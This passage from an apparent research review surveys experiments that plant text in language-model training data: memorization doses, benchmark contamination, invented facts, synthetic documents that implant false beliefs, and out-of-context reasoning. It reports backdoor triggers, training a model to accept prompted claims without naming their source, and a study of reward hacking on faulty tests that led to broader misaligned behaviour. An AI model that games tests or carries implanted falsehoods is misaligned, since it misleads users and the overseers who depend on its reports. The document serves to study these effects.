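Wei and colleagues built the Hubble models to make such comparisons in pretraining. They trained eight core models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. Each combination of model size and token count has a standard model and a perturbed model that was trained the same way but with markers added to the text. The markers include passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, court records, chats and benchmark questions. For pairs of sentences with the same meaning, the researchers randomly chose one sentence to insert and checked whether the trained model gave it a higher probability than the other.

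The number of copies of each marker was set at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256, with fewer options for the smaller datasets. For every marker with 256 copies, there were about ten with one copy and 28 with none. High copy counts need fewer markers because a model's results on strongly memorized texts vary little. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. The perturbed models did about as well as the standard ones on general benchmarks.

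The researchers wanted the model to encounter each marker as an ordinary document. Pretraining text is divided into blocks, in this case 2,048 tokens long, that contain several documents separated by a special token. The researchers picked a block at random, inserted the marker between two documents, and cut the block back to its original length without truncating the marker. No block received more than one marker. Markers still differ from ordinary documents in that they never run over from one block to the next, as ordinary documents can.

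A marker's dose is accurate only if the corpus contains no other copies of it. The researchers therefore searched the corpus for matches and removed the 7,540 documents that contained them, less than 0.002% of the total. For markers longer than 40 tokens, they looked for any exact run of tokens half as long as the marker. Short test questions would have matched too many documents, so the researchers instead dropped any question that already appeared word for word in the corpus.

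Loss-based membership inference clearly shows the effects of dose and model size. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing inserted from withheld texts in the perturbed models trained on 500 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Text | Model size | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-read books | 1B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
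| Little-read books | 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 1B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 8B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU questions | 1B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| MMLU questions | 8B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the book passages, 16 copies are as detectable in the larger model as 64 are in the smaller one. The standard 8B model, which trained on none of these texts, provides a check on the results for low copy counts. Its scores for the same groups range from 0.46 to 0.55 because the groups differ slightly by chance. The scores for a single copy all fall within that range.

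Memorization depends on corpus size as well as model size. At the same number of copies, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens memorized more than the one trained on 500 billion on nearly every task. In the larger corpus, the copies make up one-fifth as large a share of the text and are five times as far apart, and the experiment does not separate these two effects. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus. This helps less if the additional text contains more copies of the same data, as a larger web crawl might.

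Six more 1B models, trained on 100 billion tokens, received all the markers within one half or one quarter of training. When the markers were inserted only in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorization of them. When they were inserted only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. In intermediate versions of these models, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended and then declined as the models forgot the texts.

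In the finetuning experiments with canaries, late copies had less effect than early ones when the learning rate fell towards zero. Hubble's learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, which may explain why late copies still had the greatest effect. Wei and colleagues suggest placing sensitive data early in training. This advice assumes that models really forget the early data, but their tests give only a lower bound on what a model retains. The models could produce a person's random identifier when given the rest of the biography, but continued with a generic statement when given only the name, so a test using only the name would have missed the memorized identifier.

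Model depth and book popularity mattered less. Among 1B models with the same number of parameters, those with more layers memorized slightly more. A book's popularity made no noticeable difference to how easily the 1B models memorized its passages, and only a slight difference in the 8B models. The researchers had expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize because the web contains more discussion of those books.

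The paired models also provide a target for unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining. Wei and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to half of the book passages and biographies that had been inserted 256 times each. An ideal method would make the perturbed model perform like the standard one on that half without changing its performance on the other half. All three methods also worsened performance on the texts they were supposed to leave alone.

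### Memorizing a test without learning the task

Benchmark questions often end up in training data by accident, which can raise a model's score without making it more capable. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of each question raised accuracy on three of the planted benchmarks: PopQA, which asks factual questions, and HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense.

A model might also learn something general from the planted questions and do better on others from the same benchmark. Wei and colleagues tested this by comparing the perturbed and standard models on the withheld questions. They found small improvements on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag, but no others. On WinoGrande, the perturbed models did worse than the standard ones.

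WinoGrande's questions come in pairs that differ slightly and have opposite answers. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, so "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The researchers planted only one question from each pair. The perturbed models were less accurate on the partners of planted questions than on questions with no planted partner, as one would expect if they had memorized an answer and applied it to the partner, where it was wrong.

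Similarly, when Wei and colleagues planted paraphrased MMLU questions together with their answers, the models still scored no better than chance on the original wording. These models were trained on only 100 billion tokens, and a more capable model might generalize better from paraphrases.

### Correcting inflated benchmark scores

Developers can use planted questions to correct a particular model's score if those questions show how the model performs on contaminated ones. Suppose a model would answer 54% of 500 questions correctly without contamination, but it has memorized the answers to 150 of them from its training data. It gets those 150 right along with 54% of the other 350, for a score of 67.8%. Dropping the contaminated questions would restore the true score if they were as hard as the rest on average. If they were harder, the score would still be too high because the remaining questions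 would be easier than the full test.

Wei estimates two probabilities for every question. One is the probability that the question was in the training data. It comes from a membership inference score, which Wei converts into a probability by fitting a simple curve to questions whose doses are known. The other is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without contamination, estimated from how confidently a different model, Qwen3 8B, gives the right answer. The corrected credit for a question is

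P(contaminated) × P(correct if clean) + (1 − P(contaminated)) × actual result

where the actual result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers correctly, but the question was in its training data with a probability of 0.9 and the model would otherwise have got it right with a probability of 0.4, the credit is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.46.

The Hubble models provide a check on the result, because the standard model's score shows what the score would have been without contamination. Wei used half of the planted and withheld questions for fitting and drew simulated 500-question tests from the other half, with 30% of the questions contaminated. The table gives the typical error on MMLU in percentage points.

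| Contaminated questions | No correction | Contamination estimate only | Both estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The correction works very well when heavy contamination affects a random set of questions. When it affects mainly easy questions, the correction adds far more error than it removes, because the model would have answered those questions correctly anyway. A developer would rarely know which case applies. An existing method that needs no planted questions had an error of 2.1 points under heavy random contamination, almost as low as Wei's 1.8. But with single copies its error was 7.4 points, much worse than making no correction.

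The contamination estimate needs very little planted text. Wei found that ten questions spread across the doses were enough to fit the curve. Planted Wikipedia passages could also replace the test questions. Under heavy contamination, they reduced the error from 13.1 to 5.5 on MMLU and from 24.0 to 5.8 on PopQA. With 16 copies, they reduced the error on PopQA but slightly increased it on MMLU. Estimating what the model would have answered without contamination takes several hundred questions.

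The simulation is favourable in two respects. First, all the contamination consists of exact copies, whereas real test questions also leak as paraphrases. Second, Wei took the answers to the uncontaminated questions from the standard model, so the planted questions could not affect them. A developer who has only a contaminated model cannot do this.

### Ten experiments in one run

Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 GPU-hours for Hubble, far more than most research groups have available. Bordt and Pawelczyk propose running many unrelated experiments in one training run so that they share its compute. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, using the original initial weights and changing the original data only where their ten experiments required it. The run took 15 days on one machine with eight GPUs, or about 2,900 GPU-hours.

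The experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. More than two thirds of these were ordinary text from the same corpus, so the intervention was milder than the percentage suggests. The modified model's final loss on held-out text was 2.6100, compared with 2.6088 for the original, and its accuracy on benchmark questions outside the experiments was 55.15%, compared with 55.51%.

One new experiment adjusted the number of texts about fictional entities as training went on, and another tested random noise as a watermark. A third replaced 0.09% of the data with artificial arithmetic word problems of at most ten steps. Accuracy on new five-step problems rose from 5.8% to 51.5%. On 12-step problems, which were longer than any in the training data, it rose from 2.6% to 6.4%, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

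Five other experiments repeated earlier work, to see whether its results would survive in a shared run:

- Planted benchmark answers inflated accuracy by about one percentage point after four copies and by 19 points after 144. The model later forgot much of what it had gained from answers planted early in training.
- Canaries with rare tokens leaked most, followed by those with tokens the model found unlikely and then by those with random tokens. Panda and colleagues had found rare tokens more revealing than random ones in finetuning.
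- The trigger for repeating the prompt worked, as described earlier, and so did one that made the model produce gibberish. Without a trigger, it behaved much like the original model.
- The model's predictions for a batch of data improved sharply just after training on it, and much of this gain then faded.
- The model completed many texts word for word even though the researchers had removed every exact copy from its training data.

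Bordt and Pawelczyk note that these are conceptual replications. The models and some of the datasets differ from those in the original studies, so the replications can confirm the direction of an effect or the ranking of several canaries, but not the exact size of an effect. A replication could therefore have succeeded even if one experiment had shifted another's result by a few percentage points.

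### Testing for interference before training

Bordt and Pawelczyk call a set of experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same probability distribution regardless of which others are in the run. Checking this directly for ten experiments would mean training a model for each of the 1,024 possible combinations. Their alternative, continual pretraining dependence testing, continues training a partly trained model for a few steps, with about 1% of the new data coming from a single experiment. They then measure the outcomes of all the experiments and repeat the process from the same starting point with the next experiment. The results form a grid with a row for each experiment they trained on and a column for each outcome they measured. A final row gives the outcomes after training on all the experiments together.

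If the experiments are independent, only the diagonal entries, which show each experiment's effect on its own outcome, should differ from zero. The researchers first tried the method on benchmarks known to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. For their own ten experiments, all off-diagonal entries were small and statistically insignificant, and the combined row agreed with the diagonal.

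The ARC result shows that the method can detect interference. But the method is a short test on a partly trained model, so it could miss effects that build up over a long run. It also does not suit the experiment on removed texts, because that experiment removes data throughout training.

To check Hubble, Wei and colleagues ran full training for three more 1B models, one with only the copyright markers, one with only the privacy markers and one with only the benchmark questions. On the tests for each type of marker, the model with all the markers behaved like the model trained with that type alone.

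### Why canaries interfered in finetuning

Both groups concluded that interference was negligible, yet in the OpenAI finetuning study, repeated canaries raised the exposure of other canaries by several bits. The most important difference may be that the extra canaries in the finetuning study had the same format as those they affected, while the pretraining groups tested whether benchmark questions affect the memorization of biographies, or whether arithmetic problems affect triggers. Each of Hubble's single-domain models still contained markers of the same kind at every dose from 0 to 256. If biographies with 256 copies made those with four easier to memorize, they would have done so in both of the models being compared, and the comparison would not have revealed the effect.

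Hubble shows evidence of interference within a domain. The perturbed models assigned higher probabilities to withheld biographies than the standard models did, because they were familiar with the template. The effect was much greater for ELLie, a test of whether a model can work out what an incomplete sentence leaves unsaid. The standard models scored close to zero, while the perturbed models answered more than half of the withheld questions correctly. Wei and colleagues then noticed that many questions shared their first sentence, so the perturbed models had often seen part of a withheld question in another question inserted at a different dose. They concluded that ELLie could not be used to study dilution.

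The density of markers may also matter. Hubble's smaller corpus averaged 17 markers of all kinds per batch of 1,024 blocks, and the larger one averaged 3.4. Finetuning runs are far shorter, so canaries with the same format follow one another more closely. In the OpenAI study, the effect depended on whether the last copies of one group came shortly before or after those of another. Hubble's core runs scattered copies randomly throughout training, which would average out most effects of this kind.

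The measurements also differ in sensitivity. The interference in finetuning appeared in exposure at doses of one to eight copies, where memorization was still incomplete. Average accuracy over a whole domain changes little if only a few low-dose markers become easier to recall, and recall of markers with 256 copies can hardly improve.

The existing results support combining unrelated experiments in one run, but they don't establish that four copies of a biography would have the same effect in a corpus where no other biography appears 256 times. A direct test of this would keep the low-dose markers in pretraining unchanged and leave out the high-dose markers of the same kind, but neither group ran one.

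### What counts as a repetition

A count of exact copies can easily understate a text's presence in the training data, as ELLie's shared sentences show. In the experiment described earlier, Shilov and colleagues planted ten versions of each artificial sequence (the original and nine with some tokens replaced). Replacing four of about 100 tokens hardly reduced how well the model recognized the original.

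Even with 32 tokens replaced, about a third of the sequence, the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. The nine altered versions therefore strengthened the model's memory of the original. Replacements that fitted the context increased memorization more than arbitrary ones did.

Near-copies are also hard to remove. Developers often delete exact repetitions of 50 tokens or more, but four evenly spaced replacements in a sequence are enough to leave no repetition that long. In The Pile, 10% of the repeated sequences that the researchers collected had at least as many near-copies as exact copies.

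In the experiment on removed texts, Bordt and Pawelczyk gave a partly trained OLMo-2-1B the first 25 tokens of documents it had trained on and kept the sequences for which it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. They chose 1,000 of these sequences, replaced all the training data that contained them, and checked that none of the other experiments had reinserted them. The sequences were common enough that this meant replacing 1.1 billion tokens. A new model trained from scratch on the altered data still completed 74.4% of them.

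The 74.4% figure is well above the 40% that Liu and colleagues found. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not remove partial overlaps, a step that nearly eliminated the effect in the earlier study. Many of the sequences in the replication came from software licences and other standard wording, such as a genealogy site's advertising text, which appears on the web in many slightly different versions. These near-copies probably account for much of the 74.4%, but confirming this would require removing the partial overlaps too. The original model also did not complete all the sequences at other points in its training, so 100% is too high a baseline.

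The same problem affects Hubble's doses to some extent. For a 200-token passage, the search for accidental matches looked for an exact run of 100 tokens, so it would have missed a version with one word changed every 60 tokens. This hardly matters for biographies of invented people, but old books circulate in many editions and quotations. Comparisons between doses remain fair because random assignment spreads these near-copies evenly across the doses, apart from chance differences. However, a passage with a recorded dose of one may have appeared in the training data more than once if near-copies are counted.

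## Invented facts: how they are learned and how firmly they are held

Invented facts can show whether a model is able to use what it has learned. A canary such as the code 2,8,9,3 cannot, because nothing follows from it. As with canaries, researchers know how often each invented fact appears in the training data, and no other text can supply the answer if the person or place does not exist. Neither is true of real facts. Countless documents imply that Paris is the capital of France without stating it in those words, and a model could work it out from news about French politics.

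### Gains and forgetting in pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how language models learn invented facts from one training step to the next. They continued pretraining intermediate versions of the open model OLMo, with 1 or 7 billion parameters, on its original data. Every 100 steps, they replaced part of the batch with passages that GPT-4 had written about fictional entities, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. Each passage appeared ten times in identical form, ten times in different paraphrases, or once.

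Each passage came with 15 unfinished sentences, and the researchers measured the log-probability the model gave the correct endings. Five of the sentences came straight from the passage, five paraphrased it, and five required the model to combine information from several parts of it. The log-probability rose soon after each exposure to the passage and then fell until the next one. It rose most for the exact sentences, less for the paraphrased ones, and least for those that required combining information.

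To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the gain remained:

retained share = (log-probability now − log-probability before the first exposure) / (peak after the last exposure − log-probability before the first exposure)

Suppose an ending has a log-probability of −8 before the first exposure, −5 at the peak and −6.5 some time later. The retained share is then 1.5/3, or one half. The ending's probability rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, then fell to 0.15%.

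The retained share fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of further training steps doubled, so forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. The fitted equation is

change in retained share ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

where t₁ and t₂ are two numbers of steps since the peak, and a larger a means faster forgetting. For the 7-billion-parameter model midway through pretraining, a was 0.25 for exact sentences after identical copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. For sentences that combined information, it was 0.20 and 0.15. Identical copies produced larger immediate gains, but by the end of the experiment the faster forgetting had cancelled most of this advantage. The benefit of paraphrases was less consistent late in pretraining, where information the model had to combine faded faster after paraphrases (0.19) than after identical copies (0.16).

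The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. But a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues infer that more pretraining data helps because it exposes the model to more facts more often, not because the model comes to learn more from each exposure.

If the fitted line continues downward, the gain eventually disappears. A fact that recurs only after that point would have to be learned from scratch each time, however long training lasts, which could explain why models do badly on obscure facts. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between exposures that still lets a model build on what it has learned. This threshold exists only if the gain does fall to zero, as the extrapolated line implies. But they describe the forgetting as a power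 law, which never reaches zero, so some of the gain would always survive until the next exposure.

Batch size matters too. With 128 sequences per step instead of 2,048, each exposure had a greater effect, but the model forgot faster, and the estimated number of tokens until the gain disappeared was dozens of times smaller.

### Varied wording

In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that varying the wording of a fact in training data can determine whether a model can retrieve it. They pretrained small models on biographies of made-up people, finetuned them on questions about some of these people and tested them on questions about the others. The models mostly failed to answer when each person had only one biography, even though they could reproduce the text, but mostly succeeded when training included several differently worded biographies of each person.

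Those biographies followed templates. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted text closer to what a web crawl contains, so they had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write about each one in five styles. Leaving all the news articles or all the blog posts out of training made little difference to how well a model later answered questions. The models learned least from the bare lists, even though their loss on the lists fell almost to zero. But there were far fewer lists than documents, so the experiment does not separate the effect of varied wording from that of having more texts.

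Some of the gains may reflect general familiarity with the material. In a further test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two thirds of the events and asked it multiple-choice questions about all of them. Its accuracy improved nearly as much on the events left out of training as on those included. Training on web text alone brought no such improvement, so the fictional documents must have caused it. One model had written all of these documents from similar prompts, and the researchers suspect that documents about different events overlap more than intended. Only the gap between the two groups of events is good evidence that the model learned particular facts, and that gap was small.

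### Adjusting the dose during training

Most experiments fix the amount of planted text and measure the result. In one of the ten experiments in their shared pretraining run, Bordt and Pawelczyk instead chose a result and let an algorithm adjust the amount of planted text to reach it. They took four of the passages by Chang and colleagues, had a small language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times, and wrote four questions about each passage. They aimed for the probability of the correct answers to rise linearly from 0 at the start of training to 0.08 at the end.

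Every 1,000 steps, the algorithm compared the model's probability with the target for that step. It doubled the number of paraphrases in the next 1,000 steps if the probability was more than 5% below the target, and halved the number if it was more than 5% above. This caused large swings, so the researchers later capped each change, first at 256 texts and then at 64.

The probability roughly followed the target, with a lot of noise, and ended at 0.05. The finished model answered 25% of the factual questions correctly. These were open questions about fictional entities, so guessing would have scored close to zero. The algorithm had used 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million for each passage, which is 0.003% of the training data.

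Bordt and Pawelczyk offer that percentage as a rough estimate of what a model of this size needs to learn the knowledge in one text. They warn that the dose varied throughout the run and that machine-written paraphrases may be less informative than natural text. The target probably also raised the figure, because the algorithm had to keep the probability on a slowly rising line from the start, which meant replacing knowledge that the model kept forgetting. A run that concentrated the paraphrases near the end might have needed far fewer.

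Facts are easier to compare when the documents containing them are repeated a set number of times. Apertus, an open Swiss model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, was trained on fictional documents repeated in this way. Its developers adapted the collection by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, withholding one group of documents and repeating three others 10, 100 and 1,000 times. They also skipped about 2% of tokens when computing the loss, and skipped the same ones whenever a passage recurred, which largely prevents the model from reciting passages word for word. Researchers can therefore test whether a model learns the content of a text when it cannot learn the exact wording. All the planted text appeared in the first 12 trillion of 15 trillion training tokens, so a low score could reflect forgetting as well as a failure to learn.

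*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes another public training mix with 60,000 planted documents, some set in worlds with fictional science. The researchers planned to study how a model takes up beliefs from these documents but did not run the experiments.

### Recognizing a fact before producing it

How much exposure a model needs before it "knows" a fact depends on how it is tested. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) finetuned eight models from four families on 150 invented facts, each written in ten paraphrases. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. After each pass through the data, the researchers asked each model to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was right. Some proposals were wrong, and the score averaged accuracy on right and wrong proposals, so a model that always agreed would score only 50%.

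All the models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the answers themselves. For a time, they could reliably confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure but could hardly ever name it. Larger models closed the gap sooner, and one small model, Phi-4 Mini, never closed it. The training loss fell steadily while the gap opened and closed, so it did not reveal the gap.

When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to name the answer collapsed, while the ability to recognize it declined slowly and then levelled off. A model that fails to produce a planted fact may therefore still retain much of it. This complicates comparisons between experiments, because 25% accuracy on open questions would mean something very different from 25% on a recognition task.

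### Documents from a world where the claim is true

A fact about Hoibalbali meets no resistance, because nothing in earlier training contradicts it. Researchers also plant claims that a model has reason to reject, for instance that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A common method is synthetic document finetuning, which Rowan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it as follows:

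1. They began with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. If gravity follows a different law, for example, the text may need to explain why a year on Earth has not changed in length.
2. A language model listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and then specific ideas for each type.
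3. The model wrote the documents, criticized them and revised them.
4. The researchers put a short tag in front of every document and excluded the tag from the loss. They then mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They finetuned a chat model on the mixture as if it were pretraining text, without questions or answers.

Without the tag and the web pages, the finetuned model tended to bring up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. Variety mattered here too, as the documents changed the model's wider behaviour more than paraphrases of the universe context did.

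Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one per finetuning run. Each run used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The researchers sorted the claims into four classes by how plausible each would be to the model before finetuning.

| Class | Relation to what the model knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Dated after the model's training data ends, so nothing contradicts it | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
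| Before the cutoff | A conceivable but false version of a recent event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | A technical falsehood that sounds plausible | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Contradicts basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For comparison, they also stated each claim in a system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. In another comparison, they tried AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights involved in a particular association.

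### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum and colleagues say that a model believes a claim to the extent that the claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the claim in other contexts, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim as true. Another language model graded the answers and left out ambiguous ones.

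Other tests gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered but was not mentioned. The model with the cake claim had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Synthetic documents and prompts both influenced such answers, but egregious claims often did not carry over to practical tasks. AlphaEdit usually changed one aspect of a claim without changing what followed from it.

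The results for claims dated after the cutoff need some caution. Many of these claims denied surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the original model already assigned the false version a higher probability. Some of the agreement with these claims after finetuning was therefore present before it.

The researchers challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, or having another model argue against it for four turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept to the claim, while those given it only in their prompt often gave it up. Some of the document-trained models tried to persuade the opposing model with details from the universe context. For six claims implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length,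 up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made no consistent difference to how firmly it held them.

Training was less effective at implanting egregiously false claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it when solving physics problems, but could identify the error when asked to criticize a text that stated the law. A single question would have suggested that the model either fully held the law or did not hold it at all.

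Slocum and colleagues first tested the model's internal representations with an ordinary linear probe. They trained it to tell true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. Apart from many of the egregious ones, it classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. It did the same for claims that were only stated in the prompt, even though the model abandoned those when challenged. A claim can therefore pass this probe even if the model believes it only weakly.

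In a stricter test, the researchers searched for any direction in the activations that would reveal the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true claims served as a control, because a probe that merely recognized synthetic training text would have flagged them too. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed those dated after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

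A model may still believe a claim that a probe can detect. Slocum and colleagues found that one of these probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed and partly to whether it was hypothetical. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than web text does, and the probe may have responded to that difference. The smaller model's result also doesn't directly explain how the 70-billion-parameter models behaved in debate, though the group's other tests suggest that implanted beliefs are at least as deep in larger models.

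### Putting the false fact in the prompt

Finetuning a separate model for every claim takes a lot of compute. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked field of its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about roughly 1,000 false claims, putting each document's claim in that field before the document. They then inserted new claims from the same generator, which the model had not seen in training, and compared the results with those of models that were each finetuned on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

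Their score counts an answer as belief only if the model acts on the claim and never mentions the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. By this standard, the original model hardly ever believed claims in its prompt. It often acted on them but nearly always said they came from the prompt. The standard is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes ordinary prompting look worse than a test of behaviour alone would, even though a model that attributes a claim to its prompt is telling the truth.

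Training on more claims greatly raised the rate of belief in new claims. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Adding documents about the same claims had less effect. With 40 claims, going from one document per claim to 500 raised the rate from 0.21 to 0.32.

The prompted claims did nearly as well as claims implanted by separate finetuning on questions about consequences and rough numerical estimates, except for events after the cutoff. They did worse in practical tasks, where the model mentioned the prompt more often, and when a user twice insisted that the answer was wrong. Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on a claim without citing the prompt. This raised the scores, but the scores measure nearly the same behaviour that the training rewarded, so the model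 could have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the claim any more firmly.

The researchers therefore also examined the activations with the Jacobian lens, a method for estimating which words the activations in a middle layer are pushing the model towards. They counted how often these included "false", "wrong" and similar words. In the original model, such words appeared when it processed a false claim. In the models trained to accept prompted claims, they were about as rare for false claims as for true ones, both before and after the reinforcement learning. This counts against the idea that the models were only acting as if the claims were true, though training could also have removed the words without removing the models' distinction between true and false claims.

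Sutradhar and Roger found that finetuning a model on documents about a single false claim largely destroyed its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, even though its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. They asked the models about real things, well-known fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and new inventions such as the Ondari River. The original model could tell which were real, and a model given the claims in its prompt still mostly could. A finetuned model that accepts a consequence of the planted claim may therefore have become more likely to accept made-up things in general. Questions about unrelated inventions are a useful control for this.

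### Beliefs that do not guide later learning

A planted belief can pass the tests of depth and still fail to influence what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) planted the idea that reward hacking is acceptable. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training often begin to behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling the model during that training that reward hacking is allowed can prevent this broader misbehavior, and Jose and Stastny tested whether planting the same message beforehand would have the same effect.

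Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then expressed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged, and it judged examples of its own reward hacking more favourably. Next, they trained it by reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests, where it learned to cheat. Across four runs, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without being trained on the documents. When the prompt used during training gave permission to cheat instead, scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

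Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour instead of replacing it. In a second experiment, they planted a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat then expressed those views. So planted documents can steer later learning, but apparently not against a strong existing association, at least with the amounts and kinds of text they tried. The documents in the first experiment made a claim about what is acceptable, and a plain factual claim might behave differently. Still, the tests of belief depth did not predict the failure.

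### What invented facts leave out

Some patterns found with invented facts also appear with natural ones. Davidson and colleagues asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families about share index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognize the answers for the oldest and least publicized facts. With more coverage they could recognize the answer, and with still more they could also produce it, which is the same order as for Hoibalbali. They never reached this last stage with lottery numbers, whatever the year. Davidson and colleagues inferred the amount of coverage from the topic and the year, since nobody outside the companies can count the training documents.

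LMEnt (2025) made it possible to count how often natural facts occur in training data by marking entity mentions throughout Wikipedia and pretraining models with up to 1 billion parameters on the annotated text. Frequency was the main influence on whether a model learned a fact, but it did not fully explain which facts the models learned. Experiments that vary only how often an invented fact appears cannot identify the other influences.

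The documents about a planted claim usually all support it, while real sources contradict each other and go out of date. Davidson and colleagues imitated a change in the facts by rewriting every training sentence about an invented fact to give a new answer. The models soon produced the new answer, but when asked about the old and new answers separately, they accepted both. Nothing in the training data stated that the old answer was now wrong, and real updates often lack such a statement too. The Apertus developers set up a more direct conflict by planting 50 documents for each of several false facts about Pokémon, contradicting any correct information in the rest of the data.

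Real facts also turn up in passing, under different names and in texts about something else, whereas most planted documents are written to convey the fact. Sutradhar and Roger imitated this variety to some extent by varying the style and length of their documents. Some stated the claim outright, while others assumed it or mentioned it only briefly. But one or two language models wrote all of the documents from the same world description.

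Finally, a real fact is linked to many others. Text about French elections, museums or railways can reinforce a model's knowledge that Paris is the capital, even without stating it. No text outside the experiment does this for the Zorgon-Calidus government. Chang and colleagues note that the number of related facts in the data may change how often a fact has to recur. An interval between repetitions that is too long for an isolated invented fact could therefore be short enough for a real one that other text reinforces.

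## Out-of-context reasoning from planted facts

Researchers can plant a fact in the training data, leave out everything that follows from it, and test whether the model draws the conclusion. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion through non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the text the model is processing. The prompt doesn't contain the relevant facts, and the model doesn't write out intermediate steps. The reasoning could happen inside the network as it produces the answer, or earlier, while training adjusts the weights.

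To show this ability, researchers must establish that the answer depends on the planted fact, so a model that was not trained on the fact should not give that answer. They must also rule out recall, so the conclusion itself must not appear anywhere in the training data. This is rarely possible with natural facts. Evans gives the example of a model that immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has probably not memorized that answer, but he writes that researchers often do not know for sure in such cases.

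### A chatbot that answers in German

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots with different habits. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots' responses, and then asked it in English to answer questions as one of them. To answer as Pangolin, the model had to reply in German, although the prompt did not mention the language.

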